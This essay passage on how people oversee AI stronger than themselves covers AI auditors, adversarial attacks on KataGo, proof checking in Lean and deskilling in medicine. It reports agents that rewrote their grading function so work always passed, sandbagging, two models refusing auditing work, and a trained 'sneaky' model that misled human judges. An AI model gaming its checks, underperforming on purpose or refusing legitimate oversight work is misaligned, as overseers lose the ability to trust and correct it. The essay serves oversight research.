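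In a much larger test, the program estimated about 139,000 known times from their neighbours, with a median error of 12 seconds. METR points out that this makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster. In a stretch with few known times, one estimate was about nine hours off.

There is no such record to show whether a summary is fair. The investigators read many messages and selected parts of transcripts, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not read enough of the surrounding material to confirm every account the AI readers gave them. METR acknowledges that in practice it had to defer substantially to the AI readers, and says an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time without them.

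### Testing AI auditors on known cases

METR could not measure how much its AI readers had missed, because nobody knew everything the transcripts contained. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) used transcripts that human reviewers had labelled for misbehaviour. The transcripts came from a partly labelled collection of AI agents' work on METR's tests, which METR had published. Hall and Thompson gave them to five AI models, from the older GPT-5 nano to GPT-6 Astra, and compared the models' verdicts with the human labels.

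The best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately doing badly to hide an ability) when they allowed false alarms on 5% of the innocent transcripts. Every auditor flagged one of the easier cases, in which an agent had rewritten the function that graded its work so that the work would always pass, and had said so in its reasoning.

The sandbagging cases were partly artificial, because their creators had typically told a model to sabotage a task and then removed the instruction from its reasoning. Two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the auditing at all. Hall and Thompson think different instructions might have changed this, but they kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable.

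Catching more of the real cases meant accepting more false alarms. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 transcripts, and 100 of them contain sandbagging. An auditor that catches 80% of those and has a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 80 transcripts that contain sandbagging and 495 that don't. A person must read all 575 to find the 80, and the other 20 go unnoticed.

Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are not yet suitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The same figures show why. If the share of flagged transcripts is f, the share that contain sandbagging is

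(f − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05).

Here f is 0.0575, which gives the correct answer of 1%, and nobody has to read the flagged transcripts. But this works only if the two rates are right. If the false-alarm rate on the organisation's own transcripts is 6%, the auditor will flag 6.74% of them, and the formula will give 2.3%, more than double the true figure. To learn its own rates, the organisation needs someone who can recognise sandbagging to label a sample.

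### Who checks the AI that does the checking?

METR's second AI reader made the account of the malicious action worse. A third AI could have reviewed the second, and a fourth the third, but the overseer would have had to trust each review as much as the one before. If the only reason to believe each AI's report is that another AI approved it, the overseer has no grounds to believe any of them.

A longer chain is not useless if its members fail in different ways. Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of the cases of misconduct. If their misses are independent, only 4% of cases escape both. If the two models miss exactly the same cases, 20% still escape, and the second auditor has added nothing except cost. In between, the share that escapes both is

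m² + r × m × (1 − m),

where m is the share each one misses and r is the correlation between their misses. With m at 0.2 and r at 0.5, it is 12%. False alarms also build up, since two independent auditors with a 5% rate would together flag almost 10% of innocent transcripts.

The main objection is that AI models share errors. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may have the same blind spots as the systems they monitor, and the research on weak supervision found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Using models from different companies should help somewhat, but some of them may refuse the work. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model audits another from the same company faithfully or favours it. An overseer can't assume that r is low, and to measure it she needs known cases that the auditors missed.

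Spot checks against raw records can end the chain of AIs checking other AIs, because the final check then relies on a record instead of another AI's opinion. An overseer picks some of the AI's claims at random and compares each with the log, web page or measurement it refers to. If she checks 299 claims and finds them all correct, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the claims are wrong. She needs about the same number of checks however many claims there are, so a small team can check the average quality of an enormous report.

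An investigator doesn't need to be better than the AI at writing the report, but she must be able to tell whether its claims match the record, and the record must be unaltered. She can easily check a quotation or a time this way, but she can't easily check a claim that an agent "intended to deceive". Random checks are also bad at finding rare events. If only one of 1,300 transcripts contains the crucial fact and the AI readers overlook it, a person who reads 100 at random has only an 8% chance of finding it.

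### A model trained for oversight

Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, wants to make more of an AI's conclusions checkable in this way. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan to train a model specifically to answer questions about another model. It would learn from many experiments on the model it oversees, including tests in which researchers change that model's inputs, internal activity or training.

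The oversight model would turn an overseer's question into a test written as a computer program, then look for cases that pass it. A person could run the program and look at the results without having to trust the oversight model. Steinhardt gives an example of such a program for sandbagging.

- It produces 20 tasks of a certain kind, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
- It gives each task to the model under study twice, once with a label saying that this is a safety evaluation and once without.
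- A judge rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
- If the replies without the label score more than 1.5 points higher on average, the program reports sandbagging.

The oversight model is meant to find kinds of task where this happens. Its training would not depend on human labels, because running a program shows what it outputs. Steinhardt says such training data "can never be 'wrong'".

The data can be right about the program's output without answering the overseer's question. In the example, a second AI model acts as the judge and a third writes the tasks. If the judge overrates confident but careless work, the score will be wrong every time the program runs. A model that recognises a test without being told might also do badly on both versions, leaving no gap to detect. Steinhardt's team hopes to show that every well-defined question about a model can be put in this form, but someone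 still has to decide whether a given program answers the question they meant to ask.

Steinhardt published the plan in July 2026 as a research programme, with stages at which the team will find out whether it is on track. If the plan works, an overseer who could not have designed the experiment could at least repeat it. She could also read the 20 pairs of replies and notice, without knowing any programming, that the AI had solved a problem in one reply and given up on it in the other.

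## Go and chess players who grew up with stronger machines

Chess players have been behind AI for almost thirty years, while in most other professions AI has caught up with the specialists only recently, if at all. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, nine years before the birth of Gukesh Dommaraju, who won the world title in 2024.

Go followed in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Lee's only win came after three defeats, and Fortune (2016) reported that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, expected it to help his team find weaknesses in the program. In 2017, the Chinese champion Ke Jie lost all three of his games against AI.

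The best Go players still need a head start against machines. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, a free program that many professionals train with. Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. He lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. He won the third by 11.5 points, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong report, so both of his winning margins were smaller than the handicap.

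羊城晚报 also reports that when such a program leaves an unsettled group of stones alone, human opponents tend to assume it has a reply ready. This assumption is usually sensible, but it is wrong in one kind of position.

### A weakness in KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to enclose territory. Connected stones form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo learned the game by playing against itself, and it searches many possible continuations before each move.

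Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker started from random play and faced fixed copies of KataGo, from early, weak versions to stronger ones. It could look up which moves KataGo's network favoured in any position. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked that trick with a rule about passing and trained a new attacker, which found a better trick.

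The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo misjudges how safe a ring-shaped group is and doesn't rescue it in time. For most of the game, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. Like the Go programs Irving described, it has learned little beyond one opponent's weaknesses.

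Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its method himself. He won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

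Pelrine could not judge ordinary positions better than KataGo, but he could when a ring of stones was in danger. Someone with his knowledge could oversee KataGo by stepping in when a ring appeared and otherwise deferring to it.

He did not discover the weakness unaided, though. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to analyse their games, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. KataGo's excellent record did not reveal the flaw, because a track record covers only the kinds of situation that have come up. A program searching for ways to beat KataGo had to produce the situation before a person could recognise it.

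### Defences that failed

A person who understands the attack can easily defend against it, but removing the weakness from the program has been much harder. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker was losing to the updated program, dropping all 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same version, even when that version examined 4,096 positions per move, by using a slightly different ring.

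Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For one defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. The table gives the win rates of attackers that used rings. These attackers had different amounts of training, so the rates do not form a trend.

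| KataGo's training | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No practice on rings (2022) | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Practice on rings until May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on rings until December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on rings until May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |

After the nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to the attackers it had practised against, but a new attacker won 81% of its games against KataGo. The researchers had trained that attacker with less than 5% of the computing power they had used for the defended program.

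Another attacker, which did not use rings, won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move. It got KataGo to give away two stones, and KataGo played as if it could capture in return. That capture was illegal because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survived.

The researchers also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design. The new program reached professional strength but could still be beaten with rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the weakness comes from the way these programs learn. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits a mistake they share.

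The rings differ in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences look slight to a person and hardly affect how difficult the defence is, but KataGo could learn to handle one version and still lose to the next. The human players understood less about Go as a whole, but what they had learned about rings carried over better to new cases. Such knowledge helps an overseer only with weaknesses that somebody has already found.

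### How professional play changed

Players have also used the programs as teachers. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured what they call strategic tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when many unsettled parts of the board depend on one another, so that a move in one corner changes the prospects elsewhere. Professionals have kept tension higher since 2016 than they did between 2000 and 2015, and their games now look more like those of strong programs.

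AlphaGo cannot fully explain the rise, which began around 2008, when weaker Go programs were improving quickly. The measure also relies on KataGo's estimates of who will control each point. Professionals have learned to enter more complicated positions, but not to handle them as well as a machine. In evenly balanced positions, people's error rate still climbs through the late middle game, while the programs' error rate seems to stay low.

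Cerioli and colleagues cite research that links exposure to AI with better and more original moves, but also with players settling on fewer patterns. This loss of variety could matter for oversight because, if everyone learns from the same program, a second human opinion is more likely to repeat that program's mistakes.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found that many human chess concepts correspond to patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

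1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These were likely to involve ideas that it had learned late in training.
2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. A pattern of internal activity that consistently separated the two became a candidate concept.
3. They trained an early version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, to see whether it then chose better moves in new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
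4. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games accounted for the pattern better than human games did, which removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. The researchers tested some of these on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations but without an explanation or name for the idea. Finally, the grandmaster tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

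| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Taken together, their scores rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This exposed the black king. Several moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

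Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have improved because the new puzzles were easier, or because they had learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that practised on other positions might have helped distinguish these explanations, but the study had none.

The result is also limited as evidence about oversight, because the scoring measures agreement with AlphaZero. If AlphaZero had a blind spot like KataGo's, a student who copied it perfectly would get full marks. The lessons could still help someone check a machine's moves, because a grandmaster who understands why the pawn matters can notice when a similar sacrifice lacks that pawn, which someone who has only memorised the move can't do.

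Four world champions are also unusually good at learning chess, and even they may be unable to learn some of the concepts a machine uses. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied another chess program of grandmaster strength in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of its network, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which drive its best play.

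### Advisers who may be lying

A weaker player can also use stronger ones as advisers during a game. In freestyle chess, people may consult several programs before they move. *Playing Chess With the Devil*, an older essay, reports that these teams did better than programs playing alone, even though the programs were rated above 3100 and the best humans struggled to reach 2900. A human rated 200 points below a program would expect to score about a quarter of the points in a match. The human could still help the team avoid the programs' weaknesses, though this help should matter less as the programs' mistakes become rarer.

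Freestyle players know that their programs are built to find good moves. Volunteers on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the risks of AI, played games without that assurance. In *Deception Chess*, Zane (2023) describes one in which three people advised a human player against Komodo 12, a computer opponent on Chess.com. Zane gave honest advice and the other two tried to make the player lose. Somebody else assigned the roles at random and told each adviser in private, so the player did not know whom to trust. In a later game with the same arrangement, a newcomer to chess played a computer opponent rated 1400.

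The player cannot go by the majority, because most of the advisers are lying. An adviser's record during the game is also of little use, since a liar can recommend good moves for an hour and save a bad one for a moment that decides the game. If there are five such moments and the player has an 80% chance of following the honest adviser at each, the chance of doing so all five times is only 33%.

Single games like these can reveal advisers' tactics, but not how often a player would succeed. An experimenter would need about 50 games to reliably tell a player who wins 70% of such games from one who wins half. The experimenter would also need to know how the same players do without advice and with only an honest adviser. Otherwise, a win might only mean that the opponent was weak, or a loss that the player could not carry out good advice.

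### The use of an undisputed result

Pelrine knew that the ring attack worked because he won the games, so he did not need to understand Go better than KataGo. The attacking program learned the same way, from many wins and losses that nobody had to judge.

Suppose a law firm wanted to train a similar attacker to find faults in an AI's legal opinions. Someone would have to judge whether each fault it reported was real or invented. If that person knew less law than the AI, training could teach the attacker to make convincing objections instead of correct ones, as happened to critics trained against weak AI judges. Court rulings would be a better test, but they arrive late and cover only a few opinions, and a client can lose for reasons unrelated to the advice.

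Players can also repeat a game as often as they like, and a defeat does little harm. A doctor who suspects that an AI has recommended the wrong drug cannot return the patient to the same condition and try a different one, so even if the patient gets worse, the doctor doesn't know whether the alternative would have worked.

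## Mathematicians accepting AI proofs they could not have written

Mathematicians traditionally accepted a proof after other mathematicians had read it, but in 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs faster than specialists could read them. A computer program now checks whether the reasoning in many of these proofs is valid, and the result is almost as conclusive as counting the points in a game of Go.

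### How a proof checker works

Lean is a widely used proof checker whose users write both the theorem and the proof as code. Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains that every inference and calculation step must rest on earlier definitions and theorems, all the way down to basic axioms.

1. The author, who may be a person or an AI, writes the statement of the theorem, using definitions such as that of a prime number from a shared library.
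2. The author writes the proof, often with commands that make Lean search for some of the steps.
3. Lean turns this into a complete proof with every step spelled out.
4. A small program called the kernel goes through the complete proof and rejects it if any step breaks the rules.

The kernel checks every step of the proof, so it doesn't matter how the author found the steps. Someone who trusts the kernel can accept the result without following the proof or trusting the AI. Unlike the random checks in an interactive proof, which may miss an error, the kernel can miss one only if it has a bug.

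An author can still leave a gap in a Lean proof by using `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, or by adding their own axioms. But Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, and *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, a set of university course notes, points out that the placeholder appears in that list.

A tool called Comparator makes Lean's proof checking harder to get around. According to its entry on Reservoir, Lean's index of software packages, the user supplies files containing the theorem and the proposed solution, along with a list of permitted axioms, so the AI can't replace the theorem with an easier one unnoticed. Comparator can also run a second proof-checking kernel, so a false proof would have to exploit bugs in both kernels. This is a sensible precaution, since Lean has already had one bug that affected its soundness.

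Checking a very long proof also takes a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, reports that Anthropic asked the post's author to look at 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the work until Anthropic had lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

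### A checked theorem about nothing

The kernel establishes that a proof fits its statement, but the statement may not be what its author meant. Here is a small example.

```
theorem square_is_larger (x : Nat) (h1 : 0 < x) (h2 : x < 1) :
    x ^ 2 > x := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

`Nat` in the theorem means that x is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), and no natural number lies strictly between 0 and 1. The last two lines tell Lean to look for a contradiction in the conditions, and it finds one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same two lines would also prove that x squared equals 500. A reader who overlooks `Nat` could think the theorem is that any number between 0 and 1 has a square larger than the number, which is false, since the square of one half is one quarter.

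Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuously true. If the author had written `Real` instead of `Nat`, the theorem would have covered fractions, and no proof of it could have passed.

The slip is easy to see in a short theorem, but in a long one it could be buried under hundreds of definitions. A reader who can't follow the proof can still ask for an example that meets all the conditions. Nobody could supply one for this theorem. An example doesn't show that the statement is right, but it does show that the conditions can be met.

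Other errors make a formal statement claim too much. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but doesn't exclude zero. It is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so it has no valid proof. When a statement claims too much, either it is false and the AI can't prove it, or the AI proves more than anyone asked for. But an error that makes a statement claim too little can go unnoticed.

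This difference matters for theorems with long definitions. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked how they define the catalogue's exceptional groups. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the code had defined one of those groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the catalogue, and the theorem would be false. But a mistake that exempted some groups from the claim would only make the theorem weaker, so the proof is no evidence against that kind of mistake.

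### Five experts and the Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theories describe the particles that carry forces, including the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had relied on them for decades without a proof that they make mathematical sense as quantum theories in four-dimensional spacetime. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had proved this for pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026), and there is also a version in Lean.

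OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had helped set the problem years earlier in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, which he wrote with Witten.

The committee started with the Lean version of the proof rather than by reading 1,147 pages. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement of 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the Lean definitions and problem statements matched standard usage in physics and mathematics, and comparing the Lean version with the written one. A week later they began to publish the proof, but part of it was still missing, according to Lausson (2026) in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*.

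By 25 November, the committee had finished reviewing the first submission. Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI had first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

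A simpler case shows how a valid proof can fall short in this way. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists, but asks only for proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The company must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Someone who could never have written the program can notice the omission, as long as she knows what sorting is.

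Learning what Yang–Mills theory is takes much longer. The five reviewers had to know which properties would distinguish the theory from others, though they did not need to know how to construct it. People have an advantage here that doesn't depend on being better at proofs, because "Yang–Mills theory" means what physicists use it to mean. A newcomer could have run the kernel and got the same verdict on the proof as Gross, without noticing that the theorem was too weak.

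The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the construction builds on. No proof checker can detect this, since a theorem follows from its axioms regardless of who had the ideas. Readers also need the credit because older papers by people may explain a step that the AI's paper leaves obscure.

Some mathematicians objected to the committee's decision to withhold the proof during the review. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful, because it lets reviewers publish a proof along with an account of what it establishes. But they say the wider physics community should set such a policy, and until it does, they will no longer delay releases. On 25 November they published all their remaining material from OpenAI, marked as unassessed.

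### Reading the Unique Games proof

Three weeks before the Yang–Mills announcement, OpenAI had released proofs of more than 370 results at once. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles with many rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The computer scientist Subhash Khot had conjectured that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold together from those in which hardly any can. It follows that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is NP-hard.

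The proof came with a Lean certificate. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day that humans apparently still understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her. He quotes her as calling the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

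Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra to state what one component of the proof achieves, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. The proof relies on a new code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a test can detect errors. She called the construction "some alien craziness", and still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code.

By 10 November, she had given a three-hour talk on the proof. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) says that she explained where earlier attempts had got stuck and how the new code gets around the obstacle. She did not reach the analysis of soundness, the part of such a proof that deals with puzzles in which hardly any of the rules can be satisfied at once. Other experts were writing versions that should be easier to read.

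Moshkovitz used AI to understand an AI's work, as METR's investigators did, but a mistake by her assistant would have done less damage. The certificate had already established that the proof was valid, so a bad explanation could not have led her to accept a false theorem, though it could have wasted her time or misled her about why the theorem is true.

She and the other experts therefore added understanding. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen, who studies quantum computing, describes what is missing without that understanding. He discusses an AI proof that starts from his own earlier paper. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried the approach or what else it could prove.

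### Papers without a complete check

More than half of the 722 papers in OpenAI's release came without Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of these within days because of a misplaced minus sign. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, could not point to a flaw in several papers in his field because they were too vague to count as proofs. He told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that they looked far from "a proof that a person could verify". His position resembles that of the honest debater facing an obfuscated argument, except that a referee can refuse to accept a vague paper.

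The Lean code did not always state the paper's main theorem. Xena counts about 38 such cases among 290 theorems (13%). One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that it did.

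Johan Commelin, who directs an organisation that maintains Lean's main mathematical library, told Quanta Magazine that no automatic method can establish whether a Lean statement matches the theorem in a paper, so human experts have to read the code. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research that AI has translated into Lean, carries a similar notice.

The experts can at least ignore most of the code. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Anthropic's models produced 17.4 million lines of Lean to prove a generalised form of the Riemann Hypothesis. At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need more than 600 days to read them. But the part that states a theorem, which the experts still have to read, can also be long. One attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry,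 relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond the standard library.

### Training a model to write solutions that people can follow

If an argument has not been formalized so that a kernel can check it, somebody has to read it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to train a strong model to write solutions that a weaker reader could check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers, and the reader, called the verifier, was a small language model.

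1. The verifier learns from examples to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The strong model, in a "helpful" role, earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. In a "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions from both roles, and the cycle starts again.

The sneaky role exposes the verifier's weaknesses so the next round can correct them. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful model solved more problems.

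Kirchner and colleagues then gave the solutions to people with limited time to judge them. As training went on, people judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately, although only the small verifier had taken part in the training. When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check.

People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky model's solutions. The training therefore made a strong model better at misleading people as well as at explaining itself. A reader who doesn't know which role produced a solution can't take its clarity as a sign that it is right.

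The verifier could improve only because the researchers knew the correct answers. Like the evaluators in the 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, the human readers lacked time more than ability, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who could never solve the problem. Later results are less encouraging, because in the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a solver that had to write short numbered steps still learned to fool its judge.

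### Claims that nobody can state exactly

A proof checker is useful only when somebody has stated the claim exactly, and even in theoretical physics, only part of the work can be stated that way. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished calculations, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. GPT-6 Astra's answers at first matched nearly 90% of the human solutions. When the researchers asked it to find its mistakes in the rest, it instead pointed out subtle errors in the human solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Andreas Karch, a physicist who contributed one of the wrong solutions, now uses Astra to look for errors in his old papers.

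The physicists could settle these disagreements because each question had a definite answer. Suvrat Raju, who created the test, does not plan a second version. He says physicists have roughly reached the limit of well-defined calculations they can set, and that open research questions can't serve as a test in the same way. A physical theory also has to agree with experiment. The Yang–Mills proof shows that the theory is consistent, but it took measurements to show that nature follows anything like it.

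The gap is wider for practical decisions. Suppose an AI proposes a dam and proves that a wall of a certain thickness will withstand a flood of a certain height, given the strength of the concrete. The kernel could confirm every step, and the dam could still fail because the flood height was estimated from measurements taken in dry years. No proof could establish whether the electricity is worth the loss of the village in the valley.

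Honesty is just as hard to put into a formal statement. Suppose a company wants proof that an AI's safety report is honest, and defines an honest report as one with no false sentences. A report that describes nineteen successful tests but omits a twentieth that failed would meet that definition.

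## Trainees who learn with AI from the start

An engineer who has run safety tests herself may notice that a report omits one of the twenty tests she expects, and ask about it. Someone who has only read AI-written reports might not know that anything is missing. Cases like this support the common view that nobody can check work they never learned to do.

Osano (2026) argues in *Ascertaining Learning*, an essay on university mathematics, that a student can't judge an integral she could never compute, or spot an error in a derivation whose correct form she never learned. Quinn (2026) gives a reason in *AI In Dental Education*: a learner without basic knowledge has nothing of her own to compare a plausible answer with.

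The non-experts in sandwiching experiments came from outside the field, and experts could still check their answers. Trainees would normally become the next experts. If AI does the work they would have learned from, a hospital may eventually have nobody who can check the answers.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

In October 2025, Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol named three risks to doctors' skills in a short *Lancet* article, which Pakenham-Walsh (2025) quotes in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*. Ke and colleagues used the same terms in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The definitions below follow Quinn's account of the Ke paper, and the example of never-skilling comes from BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026).

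| Term | What happens | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Someone loses a skill she had | An experienced doctor gets used to AI that points out growths in the bowel, and finds fewer of them when it is off |
| Never-skilling | Someone never acquires the skill | A trainee always gets her first list of possible diagnoses from AI, and never learns to draw one up |
| Mis-skilling | Someone learns the AI's mistakes | A student picks up an AI's biased link between a disease and one sex, and repeats it in her own diagnoses |

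A deskilled doctor may recover her skills with practice, but a never-skilled doctor has none to recover. A mis-skilled doctor repeats the AI's mistakes even when she forms her own opinion, so having her judge each case before she sees the AI's answer would not expose those mistakes.

According to Cottingham (2026), Liu and colleagues propose that never-skilling arises when AI supplies the answers and students don't have to reason. In their account, students also fail to learn when to trust an output and when to verify it, and they stop noticing when they are unsure. A student with those last two problems would be a poor overseer even if she had memorised the facts.

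### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

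Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. They found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 examinations in both periods.

Nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) still lists seasonal variation, other trends over time and further differences between patients as possible explanations. The doctors also had 27.6 years of experience on average, so the study can't show what happens to people who learn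 with AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026). The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
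| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

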